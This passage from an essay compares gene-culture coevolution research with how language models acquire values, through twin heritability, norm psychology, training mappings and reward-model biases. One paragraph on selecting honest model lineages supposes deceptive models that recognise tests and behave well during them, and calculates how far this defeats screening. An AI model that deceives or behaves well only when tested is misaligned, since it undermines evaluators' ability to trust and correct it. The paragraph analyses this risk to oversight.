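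Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, came closer to a test. They questioned 759 people from four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid one another's cattle. Across 49 norms, the average F<sub>ST</sub> between these peoples ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. With two equal groups, this is like a split of 65 per cent against 35 at the low end and 73 against 27 at the high end. The largest genetic F<sub>ST</sub> among 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002, or about 52 per cent against 48. B would have to be about 4 to 10 times C at the Kenyan cultural figures, and about 500 times C at the Congolese genetic figure.

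Handley and Mathew also read people 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger. The more two groups differed culturally, the less often people thought that a member of one should cooperate with a member of the other. A rise in F<sub>ST</sub> from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted rate. Geographical distance had no significant effect of its own, but its correlation with F<sub>ST</sub> was 0.93, so the two are hard to separate. The researchers' best reply is that norms about raiding predicted cooperation most strongly and were less correlated with distance (0.63). As an exception, the Rendille were readier to help the Samburu than to help another Rendille clan. This looks more like politics than group selection, since the likely reason is that the Rendille are few and need a strong ally.

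The size of the cultural differences depends on which groups and norms researchers choose. Within a country, only about 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in World Values Survey answers is between ethnic groups. Even at the highest Kenyan figure, nearly four-fifths of the variation is among people of the same ethnic group.

### Fairness across societies

Researchers use the ultimatum game to measure fairness. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and published the results in 2001. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon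 to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. People in all 15 societies departed from purely selfish play, which is consistent with a shared disposition, but what counted as a reasonable offer varied widely.

Chudek and Henrich report that offers in economic games are fairer where people depend more on markets, and that people are more willing to punish in larger communities. They interpret this as evidence of norms for dealing with strangers, which markets require. Describing the game in a way that reminds players of a local custom also changes how they play, and the same description has different effects in different populations. Generosity in the games keeps developing until people are in their mid-twenties, which suggests that it depends on learning. However, people may also be generous because each has learned from their own experience in markets that dealing fairly benefits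 them.

Migration provides another way to test whether norms belong to groups or to individuals. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* cites a study that followed Hadza hunter-gatherers as they moved from camp to camp. The camps kept their different levels of giving even though their members changed. If each person's generosity were fixed, so much movement should have evened out the differences between camps.

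The populations on either side of Switzerland's language border are almost identical genetically, yet *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* finds lasting cultural differences between them in choices that affect how many children people have and how long they live. Culture can therefore maintain differences in behaviour between neighbouring groups, even where biological selection should matter most.

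Marcus and Cetin (2023), in *Genetic predictors of cultural values variation between societies*, argue the opposite for at least one value. They examined two variable stretches of a gene that affects serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. One version has a frequency of 26 per cent in Germany and 85 per cent in Singapore. Across 53 countries, after controlling for the main environmental influences, they found that the two stretches accounted for 23.6 per cent of the variation in "monumentalism", a cultural dimension involving pride and a fixed sense of self, but none of the variation in individualism. However, countries are not independent cases, because neighbours often share ancestors, religions and history. A gene variant that spread through old migrations will tend to correlate with some values that spread along the same routes, whether or not it affects them.

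### Twins and heritability

Comparisons between societies cannot explain why one villager cares more about fairness than her neighbour. To study differences between individuals, researchers often use twins. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins on average half of the DNA that varies between people, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike, genes are the likely reason. The simplest calculation uses the correlation between identical twins, r<sub>I</sub>, and between fraternal twins, r<sub>F</sub>:

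genetic share = 2(r<sub>I</sub> − r<sub>F</sub>)

shared environment = 2r<sub>F</sub> − r<sub>I</sub>

The remainder, 1 − r<sub>I</sub>, is due to experiences that twins don't share and to measurement error. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations for cooperativeness of 0.59 among 423 identical pairs and 0.40 among 408 fraternal pairs. The genetic share is therefore 0.38, the shared environment 0.21 and the remainder 0.41. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the genetic share is wide, from 0.19 to 0.57.

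The formulas assume that the effects of genes simply add up, that parents are no more alike genetically than strangers, and that identical twins are not treated more alike than fraternal twins. These assumptions can fail. For persistence, the Swedish correlations were 0.56 for identical twins and 0.11 for fraternal twins, which would make the genetic share 0.90, an impossible value because it exceeds the identical twins' correlation. The published estimate, from a model that rules out impossible values, is 0.52. Social attitudes are also harder to analyze because people tend to marry those who agree with them. To account for this, a study described in *Missing compared to what?* added data on spouses to Australian twins' answers to a 50-item questionnaire on conservatism.

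Cooperativeness is a character trait, and someone can be cooperative without thinking cooperation important. Other twin research measures something closer to values. *The winding roads to adulthood* reports a heritability of 0.53 for environmental concern among young adults. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) report that twin studies have found genetic influences common to values and personality. They added up genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, and compared the total with people's values. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as tradition and security close together and conflicting ones opposite. The association rose on one side of the circle and fell on the other, as expected if genes affect broad priorities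 more than single values.

So values are partly heritable, but heritability has a narrower meaning than it seems to. It is a ratio,

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

where variance measures how much people in a particular population differ. A heritability of 0.38 means that genetic differences account for 38 per cent of the variation in cooperativeness among those twins. It does not mean that 38 per cent of anyone's cooperativeness comes from genes.

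In Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford’s Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Marcus Feldman uses a rectangle to explain why it is difficult to separate the contributions of genes and culture. A trait is like the rectangle's area, with genes as one side and culture as the other, and knowing only one side reveals little about the area. Suppose three rectangles are each 5 centimetres high, with widths of 2, 4 and 6 centimetres. Width accounts for all the variation in their areas, so its "heritability" would be 1. But it makes no sense to attribute the middle rectangle's 20 square centimetres entirely to its width, or to ask how many of them come from its height. Similarly, a woman's refusal to lie depends on emotions she may have inherited and on rules she learned, and it may be impossible to divide her honesty into a genetic part and a cultural part.

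Heritability also changes when culture changes. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna) discusses a study of reading and spelling in which heritability among Australian twins was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 in first grade. Among Swedish and Norwegian twins, it rose from 0.33 in kindergarten to 0.79 in first grade. Australian kindergartens teach reading, while Scandinavian children learn it at home or not at all until first grade. School made the Scandinavian children's experience more alike, so genes accounted for more of the remaining differences. For example, if genetic variance stayed at 1, a fall in environmental variance from 2 to 0.25 would raise heritability from 0.33 to 0.80.

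Culture can also hide or expose genetic differences. Sunscreen, for example, reduces the effect of genes for pale skin on the risk of skin cancer. A change in values can raise the measured influence of genes without changing the genes themselves. Uchiyama and colleagues cite a large rise in the heritability of fertility in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, probably because new social values made more choices about children acceptable. When everyone had to marry young and have a large family, a disposition to want few children would have had little effect on how many they had.

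*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* notes that the shared environment, which includes the home twins grow up in, usually has modest effects on adult traits. This helps explain how that could be true even if culture supplies the content of values. Part of the explanation is that a norm everyone holds creates no differences between people. If every family in a sample teaches that stealing is wrong, a twin study cannot measure how much that teaching contributes. Twin studies also count what people learn from friends their twin doesn't have as unshared environment, though it may be just as cultural. And 94 per cent of the twin pairs in research up to 2012 came from Western populations, according to a review that Uchiyama and colleagues cite, so the research left out most of the world's cultural variation.

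### A larger role for evolved content

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, attribute more of the content of human values to genes. They argue that selection gave people many specialised mechanisms, such as those for exchanging favours and choosing mates, that respond to circumstances. Two societies may therefore have different values without anyone transmitting them, because the same mechanisms respond differently to different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides call this "evoked culture". For example, a society where hunting depends heavily on luck might value sharing more because each hunter can see that he will sometimes come home with nothing.

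They and their colleagues also offer an explanation for kindness to strangers that doesn't require group selection. People evolved in small societies where they might well meet a stranger again. If someone gives up 1 unit to help and would gain 10 from a lasting partnership, helping is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of meeting again is above 10 per cent. People who evolved to follow that principle would often be generous to strangers they will never meet again, including anonymous partners in an experiment.

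Chudek and Henrich reply that foragers and other primates do meet strangers, and that the theory cannot explain why some groups cooperate only in war and fishing while others with the same ecology and technology cooperate only in house-building and ritual. The second point is stronger, because evoked culture should produce similar values in similar conditions. The Swiss border evidence supports the same conclusion. The ultimatum results are more ambiguous, because a market is a source of norms but could also evoke fairness. To separate the two theories, researchers could follow groups with different histories that move into the same conditions. Evoked values should converge within a generation or so, while transmitted values should continue to reflect where each group came from.

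### Is norm psychology itself learned?

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes (2023) gives genes a smaller role. She agrees that people learn the content of norms from others, but argues that they also learn how to think about norms. In her account, natural selection enlarged people's general ability to learn and remember, drew their attention to faces and voices, and made them more sensitive to approval. Children build the rest from what adults and other children say about what is allowed or forbidden. She calls the result a "cognitive gadget" and compares it with reading, which is important in many societies although nobody has inherited a mechanism for it.

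Much of the evidence for an inborn norm psychology comes from children. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish an unfair division between other people. Children also copy an adult's pointless actions, which chimpanzees leave out. Heyes replies that an ability can appear early because children learn it early. By age three, children have had years of praise and scolding, and they may object to the puppet simply because unfamiliar things are unpleasant.

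Heyes also explains the internalisation of norms by general learning. If a Victorian child earns a smile each time she gets up for an adult, getting up can itself become pleasant, and she will keep doing it without the smile. Chudek and Henrich point out that following norms activates the brain's reward circuits. Heyes takes this as support for general learning, because the same circuits respond to food and money.

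Heyes also cites evidence against a specialised mechanism for norms. Children between 4 and 13 who hear that a group commonly listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who listens to another, and some say it isn't allowed. Adults in 30 European countries tended to find practices such as paying cash to avoid tax more justifiable if they thought them common. If people had a mechanism dedicated to norms, they should not so easily confuse what people ought to do with what people usually do. Chudek and Henrich could answer that norm psychology originally served to copy the majority, although Heyes would reply that a bias affecting all social learning is not a mechanism for norms. People also seldom make sacrifices to punish wrongs done to strangers outside the laboratory, which suggests that punishment experiments may partly measure a wish to impress the experimenter.

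The argument from enforcement fits both accounts. In the example of quick and slow learners, selection favours any variant that makes people quicker to learn rules, whether it builds a special mechanism for norms or makes disapproval hurt more. Heyes proposes comparing what children can do with what they have had the chance to learn. Understanding norms before their surroundings could have taught them points to genes, while understanding that varies with how much information they received points to learning. She thinks training studies can help, and that researchers on norm psychology have made too little use of differences between species and between groups or individuals within one society.

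The most informative cases would be children who see people keep and enforce rules but hear little talk about them, such as deaf children whose parents do not sign. If norm psychology is inherited, these children should distinguish a forbidden act from an unusual one at about the same age as other children. If Heyes is right, they should behave well at the usual age, because general learning is enough for that, but grasp the difference later.

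## Which part of training would be the genes, and which the culture?

Heyes and her opponents disagree about how much of norm psychology is genetically inherited, but they agree that genes are in the DNA and that culture is what people learn from one another. A language model has no DNA, and people have mapped genes and culture onto parts of its training in at least four ways. Each mapping leads to a different account of where a model's values come from.

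### Pretraining as evolution

One mapping treats pretraining as evolution and fine-tuning as what an animal learns after birth. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, makes this comparison in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), a reply to Richard Sutton. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks an AI system should learn from its own experience from the start, as animals do, without a long stage of imitating web pages. Karpathy doubts that animals start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do that if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random and learning from the results, so evolution must have prepared its brain in advance. Karpathy thinks a neural network with billions of weights needs a head start too. Developers aren't going to re-run evolution,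 but they have a lot of internet text, so he writes that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution".

Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interview with Sutton had prompted the post, interviewed Karpathy in *AGI is still a decade away*. Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way of learning, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. A genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution cannot give a newborn a finished set of weights.

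Patel also suggested a way to defend the comparison between pretraining and evolution. A pretrained model can pick up a new pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given the sizes and prices of several houses, it can estimate the price of another. Nobody programmed this ability, which emerged from predicting text. If pretraining produces something that can learn, it resembles evolution in that respect.

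Karpathy told Patel he was "right to push back", and distinguished the knowledge a model gains in pretraining from the internal procedures it develops for learning from a prompt and solving problems. He suspects that the knowledge often hinders models, because they fall back on what is common on the internet when a task calls for something unusual. He would like to remove much of it and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core". The core would fit Patel's picture of evolution better, but nobody yet knew how to separate it from the rest.

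Patel's contrast may also be too sharp. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that evolution does supply a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, using very little data. The zebra is a good example. Another is the readiness to avoid meat that Henrich and Henrich proposed in their work on Fiji, if it is inherited, because it directs learning towards a particular conclusion. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from knowledge, because a person who reasoned equally well but knew much less would think worse in practice.

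Karpathy has larger reservations. He says that developers are making "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate human documents. In supervised learning, the trainer dictates the correct output at every step, and Karpathy agrees with Sutton that this hardly ever happens to animals. For example, a foal may watch its mother run, but nobody moves its legs for it. People also intervene throughout a model's training by writing the text, choosing the examples and deciding which tasks to use for reinforcement learning. Karpathy thinks ghosts could become more like animals with further training, or could end up as different from them as planes are from birds. He told Patel that pretraining was the practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning could work. His comparison is therefore mostly about the purpose of pretraining, and he does not claim that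 it works like natural selection.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that both pretraining and reinforcement learning fall somewhere between human evolution and human learning. Pretraining looks too slow to be like childhood, since models read trillions of tokens, far more than any person hears or reads. Models also start with random weights, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles. Amodei places in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning, and thinks some human ways of learning have no counterpart in models.

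Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that pretraining is meant to do what both evolution and childhood do, and that it has no real human analogue. He thinks evolution may have the advantage in emotions. He recalled reading about a person who lost all emotion through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that evolution built emotions into people's running sense of whether things are going well, and he isn't sure that pretraining gives a model any equivalent. One remembered case is weak evidence, but the point matters for values because dual inheritance theorists count shame and guilt among the main things that genes contribute.

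Treating pretraining as evolution helps explain why fairly brief fine-tuning can produce a useful assistant, since pretraining has already supplied so much. However, it leaves no clear role for culture. Fine-tuning would correspond to learning after birth, but only some of that learning is cultural, such as a girl learning a taboo from her grandmother. A foal also learns to balance after birth, without any culture. The text used in pretraining is information that people recorded for one another, so a model that learns from it is learning culture by the definition that Richerson and colleagues use. Yet this mapping puts nearly all of that culture on the genetic side.

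### Pretraining as cultural learning

If evolution supplies a way of learning, the nearest equivalent in AI is what developers choose before training begins, which includes the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns tokens into predictions), the algorithm for adjusting the weights, and an objective such as predicting the next token. On this mapping, these choices are the genes, and pretraining is already cultural learning, because the model learns from what people have written much as a child learns from what people say.

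*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) supports the cultural half of this mapping. It describes language models as products of cultural evolution, because language has come to encode a society's knowledge and practices, and a model compresses the patterns in that language. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a related proposal in 2025, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026). They regard large models as a cultural and social technology, closer to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than to minds. In their view, such a model reorganises human culture and returns an imperfect version of it.

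That proposal supports calling the training text culture, but it makes it harder to compare the model to a child, since a printing press can spread a taboo without learning it. Still, the theory defines culture broadly, as socially acquired information that affects behaviour, and a model's answers do depend on its training text. Whether this is enough to make the model a cultural learner, or just an elaborate store of culture, depends on how important one thinks it is for a learner to have its own aims.

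This mapping explains why a base model can reproduce manners, taboos and arguments about lying before any fine-tuning. The mapping's weakness is that the genes contribute so little. People seem to inherit social emotions and a tendency to learn from respected elders, but nothing in an architecture corresponds to shame, and the weights start out random.

The usual pretraining objective also doesn't favour respected sources. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in 70 per cent of stories about a woman who secretly eats a forbidden food, she tells her grandmother the truth, and in the rest she lies. A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that exaggerates the majority to 0.9 has a loss of 0.76. In Boyd and Richerson's terms, the objective rewards copying with no conformist bias, and it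 gives a wise woman's account no more weight than an anonymous forum post. Developers can include more text from sources they trust, but then the bias comes from their choice of text, not from how the model learns.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* offers a position between these two mappings. This 2025 paper treats evolution as a process that adjusts a neural network's starting state so that it will learn well later. In simplified form, evolution and pretraining then solve different problems:

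evolution: choose the start that maximises fitness(learn(start))

pretraining: choose the weights that minimise prediction error(weights)

The results of learning appear in the first line, so they affect which starting states survive, which is known as the Baldwin effect. They do not appear in the second line, because ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights to predict text, regardless of what fine-tuning will later require. A base model may be an excellent starting point for fine-tuning, but pretraining did not select it for that. The results of learning do influence the choice of base model when a developer fine-tunes several and keeps the one that responds best.

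Some researchers use one term for both inheritances. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) defines "cultural genes" as the systematic value orientations that models inherit from their training text. The study tests whether a model's answers consistently lean towards the known average of some cultural group, for example by favouring individual achievement over group harmony. But dual inheritance theory treats genes and culture as separate inheritances. If values learned from text count as genes, it is hard to study how genes and culture affect each other, because the same information counts as both. The term also suggests that the values come from the text, which the study cannot establish. It compared GPT-4 with a Chinese chatbot, and because both were finished products, any difference between them could have come from fine-tuning.

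### Culture after fluency

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Kush Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, places culture later in training. He compares training a model to teaching a child, an analogy he calls "imperfect". The company that makes the model takes it from babbling to fluency, then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An application developer, who adapts the model for a particular use, can then teach it culture, which for Varshney includes specialist knowledge, social norms, laws, customs and beliefs. Culture is therefore only part of fine-tuning, since the company has already used fine-tuning to teach the model to converse.

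One of Varshney's examples is UlizaLlama, which the organisation Jacaranda Health made for people in East Africa. Jacaranda took the existing model Llama 2 and continued training it on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili. It then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about healthcare, farming and other local subjects, as a step towards a digital service for mothers. Continued training on text normally uses the same method as pretraining, so the method can't be what makes this stage cultural. Varshney notes that the techniques are essentially the same whether the aim is to follow instructions or to respect social norms. He cares about who does the teaching. He argues that companies with closed models impose their own, mostly Western, morality on everyone else, and he wants communities to be able to teach models theirs.

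*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) turns a similar comparison into a training method. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed that people learn culture by imitation, instruction or collaboration, and the method covers the first two. Since human learners also need to understand what others intend, the training data combine conversations with descriptions of the speakers' intentions. The researchers test the resulting models with the World Values Survey. The method is designed to make fine-tuning more like cultural learning, so it isn't evidence that ordinary fine-tuning already works that way.

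Varshney's comparison explains how developers can turn one base model into several assistants with different manners, much as children with similar abilities grow up with different taboos. But neither stage in the comparison corresponds to genes. Both are social learning, because children become fluent by listening to other people, just as they learn taboos from them.

Becoming fluent in a language also involves learning some of its speakers' culture. Someone who learns Kiswahili from letters, sermons and advice columns learns something about how its speakers treat their elders. Varshney partly accepts this, noting that a model's maker can teach some culture in pretraining by including plenty of text on favoured topics and filtering out taboo ones, and that some unwanted cultural content gets in anyway. His boundary between fluency and culture is therefore better understood as dividing responsibility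 between companies than as separating two kinds of information.

### Lineages of models

The remaining mapping follows families of models over many training runs, because evolution happens to populations. Developers copy a model or its design, modify it, and keep the versions that do well. The designs and weights that pass from one model to the next are the genes, and the text that circulates among people and models is the culture. In the blog post *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel argues that this process meets the usual conditions for evolution because models vary, modified copies keep most of their parent's traits, and developers use some models far more than others.

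Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for family resemblance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, many of them compressed copies. The researchers used each model's metadata, such as its licence, task and languages, as a stand-in for DNA. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than models paired at random.

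But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each copy had a 10 per cent chance of changing a trait to one of many alternatives, a child would match its parent 90 per cent of the time, and two siblings would match each other only about 81 per cent of the time. Siblings can be more alike when changes tend to go in the same direction. If the parent works in many languages and each developer has an 80 per cent chance of relabelling the copy as English-only, a child matches its parent 20 per cent of the time, while two siblings match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Laufer and colleagues found a drift towards English-only labels, more permissive licences and shorter documentation.

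The study suggests that the market or developers' habits push models in these directions. Some of the resemblance between siblings may arise because developers increasingly rely on templates and automatically generated text to describe their models. More importantly, the study shows that labels such as licences run in families, but these labels are not values. A model could keep all its parent's labels and still give quite different advice about lying.

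Who does the selecting also matters. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control which AI systems reproduce, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. Most of what happens on Hugging Face looks like breeding, since a person decides to make each new version or sets up the software that does. Boudry has argued that Müller and his colleagues overstate how close AI is to a dangerous form of Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. This principle supports acting early, but it does not show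 that people have lost control over which models reproduce.

Breeding can still connect human and machine culture. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how people's choices among algorithms shape machine behaviour, which then influences people. In a 2025 conversation with Karpathy, Patel raised the researcher Quintin Pope's point that new models can start from accumulated human knowledge. But Karpathy then told him that language models had no real equivalent of culture. He imagined a model editing its own huge scratchpad as it reads and works, or writing books for other models. Their points were partly about different things, since a model can inherit plenty of human culture even if models create none among themselves.

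Following lineages provides the generations that an inheritance system needs and a single training run lacks. But it does not explain how any one model comes to hold a value, so it still needs an account of training. The genes in this approach are also hard to separate from culture. An architecture often spreads because developers read about it in a paper, which is social learning among developers, not models.

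### Where would a model's honesty come from?

Suppose a chatbot consistently advises people not to lie. The four mappings locate the origin of this honesty in different places.

If pretraining is evolution, the model enters fine-tuning with something like an inherited disposition. It might tend towards honesty, for example, because in most of the text it has learned to predict, people need an excuse for lying but not for telling the truth. Fine-tuning would then strengthen this tendency, as experience might strengthen a child's natural dislike of deceiving people.

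If pretraining is cultural learning, the same tendency comes from the parents, novelists and forum users who wrote about lies and their consequences. The architecture makes it possible to learn honesty but doesn't favour honesty over deceit. The tendency appears at the same point in training under both mappings, but it resembles a lesson under this one and an instinct under the other.

In Varshney's comparison, a base model may know what honesty is, but someone has to teach it which standard of honesty to follow. One health service might teach its assistant that a woman owes her elders the whole truth, while another might teach its assistant that she may keep quiet as long as she doesn't lie. The value then comes from the developer, or from the community the developer acts for.

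Honesty spreads across a lineage of models because developers keep and copy the ones that deceive people least. Müller and his colleagues, in an abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, propose treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures to disfavour deception. But developers can select only on what they observe. Suppose 10 per cent of a set of candidate models are deceptive, and a test rejects nine in ten of these and none of the honest ones. Deceptive models then make up about 1.1 per cent of those that pass. If half of the deceptive models can recognise the test and behave well during it, and the test still catches nine in ten of the others, that share rises to about 5.8 per cent.

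| Mapping | Genes | Culture | Explains | Leaves out | Origin of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretrained weights | No separate place; part of later learning | Why short fine-tuning can work | That the text is itself culture | A disposition formed in pretraining |
| Pretraining as cultural learning | Architecture, algorithm, objective | Human writing | Why base models know norms | Inherited social emotions | The people who wrote the text |
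| Culture after fluency | None | Norms and knowledge taught for a particular use | Why one base model can yield different assistants | Culture carried by language | The developer or community that teaches it |
| Lineages of models | Designs and weights that developers copy | Circulating text | Change from one model to the next | How one model learns a value | Developers' choice of which models to copy |

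These accounts can all be partly true of the same chatbot. Its honesty may need text that distinguishes truth from lies, an algorithm that can learn the distinction, examples that apply it to advice, and a developer who discards the versions that fail. Comparing the chatbots on sale would not show how much each contributes, for the same reason that heritability does not show how much of a person's honesty is genetic. If every company fine-tuned equally hard for honesty, most of the remaining differences between their models would come from the text and the design, even if none would be reliably honest without fine-tuning.

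## Do values from pretraining survive fine-tuning?

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning by keeping one stage fixed and changing the other. If pretraining gives a model something like inherited dispositions, those dispositions should still have an effect after fine-tuning. In some experiments they do, and in others a small amount of later training removes them. Much depends on what the researchers measured and on whether the later training contradicted the earlier values or was unrelated to them.

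### What the KL penalty preserves

In RLHF, the KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting probabilities. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for a model that balances reward and penalty perfectly:

π<sub>r</sub>(y|x) ∝ π<sub>base</sub>(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is a prompt and y an answer, π<sub>base</sub> is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, r is the answer's reward, and π<sub>r</sub> is its probability after fine-tuning. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled so that they add up to 1. This β is one divided by the weight of the penalty, so a high β means a weak penalty. (In the earlier formula for RLHF, β was the weight itself.)

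At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires r − (1/β) ln(π<sub>r</sub>/π<sub>base</sub>) to be the same for every answer, and solving for π<sub>r</sub> gives the formula.

Suppose a base model advises the woman to lie to her grandmother in 90 per cent of its replies and advises against lying in the other 10 per cent. The reward model scores the honest advice higher. If β times the difference in reward is 1, the odds of honest advice grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, but its probability rises only to about 23 per cent. The two kinds of advice become equally likely when β times the difference reaches ln 9, or about 2.2, and honest advice reaches 90 per cent at about 4.4. If the base model had given honest advice only once in a thousand replies, the two would become equally likely at about 6.9. The penalty is a little like Wilson's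 leash, except that developers choose how strong the penalty is.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. In practice, an answer that the model almost never produces is unlikely to be learned either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. One fine-tuned version produced the target answer 42.8 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning began. The unmodified model and another fine-tuned version produced it 0.0 per cent of the time and never generated it during training, so they learned nothing. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because developers supply the answers.

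The formula for fine-tuning resembles the one for natural selection, but this is poor evidence that fine-tuning works like selection on genes, because any process that multiplies shares by some factor and then rescales them fits the same formula. Natural selection multiplies the odds of a gene variant by 1 + *s* each generation, and fine-tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(β × the difference in reward). Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, also has this form, yet nobody would call a medical diagnosis based on it a case of evolution. For example, if 10 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test result is 2.7 times as likely in those who have it, a patient with that result has a 23 per cent chance of being ill.

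The formula also describes an ideal that real training only approximates, and it doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which normally has no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning may keep a model near its starting point even without the penalty. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research suggesting that when a model learns from its own answers, training tends towards the solution closest to the starting model.

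### Love and freedom

In the grandmother example, the base model affects only the starting probabilities, not the reward. In practice, developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model on preference judgements, so the reward may also carry traces of a base model.

Christian and colleagues looked for such traces in ten leading reward models. Four were based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3, and they had between 2 and 27 billion weights. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to different words as answers. In earlier work, they had noticed that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

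To test this more widely, they used lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (the pursuit of individual goals), such as "success" and "skill", or with "communion" (relationships with other people), such as "love" and "friendship". Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. In another 27 versions, which asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests that the scores reflect approval rather than a mere preference for certain words.

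The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring words included five communion words (about relationships) and no agency words (about achievement). The Llama-based models' top ten also included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Results for other moral concepts were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so the ranking is hard to interpret as approval of authority.

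The same split appeared in the language models underneath. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B (2 and 3 billion weights) differed in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both after instruction tuning and in their purely pretrained versions. Christian and colleagues then used the KL formula in reverse. If fine-tuning multiplies probabilities by a function of the reward, the ratio between two models' probabilities reveals the reward that would turn one into the other:

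implicit reward = constant + (1/β) · log(π<sub>2</sub>/π<sub>1</sub>)

This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to produce. "Freedom" had the highest score in the reward that would turn the small Gemma into the small Llama, and "Love" had almost the lowest. They repeated the comparison on 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly widened with model size.

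Christian and colleagues tested whether enough preference data could remove the difference by training new reward models from the small Gemma and Llama models with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it.

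Qwen2.5-3B was an exception. A reward model built from it favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its difference from the Llama-based model persisted with the largest dataset. A striking gap between Gemma and Llama also remained in another pair of reward models, which other developers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. But their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved its biases too.

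The controlled experiments began with instruction-tuned models, so they show that reward models inherit preferences from their starting model. The evidence that these preferences go back to pretraining comes from the separate comparison of pretrained models, and nobody varied the pretraining text to find what caused the difference. Christian and colleagues also note that they trained only small reward models, that one-word answers restricted the questions they could ask, and that other values might need more data to change. A preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on the advice a chatbot gives about a real conflict between freedom and family.

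### Where a model's stances come from

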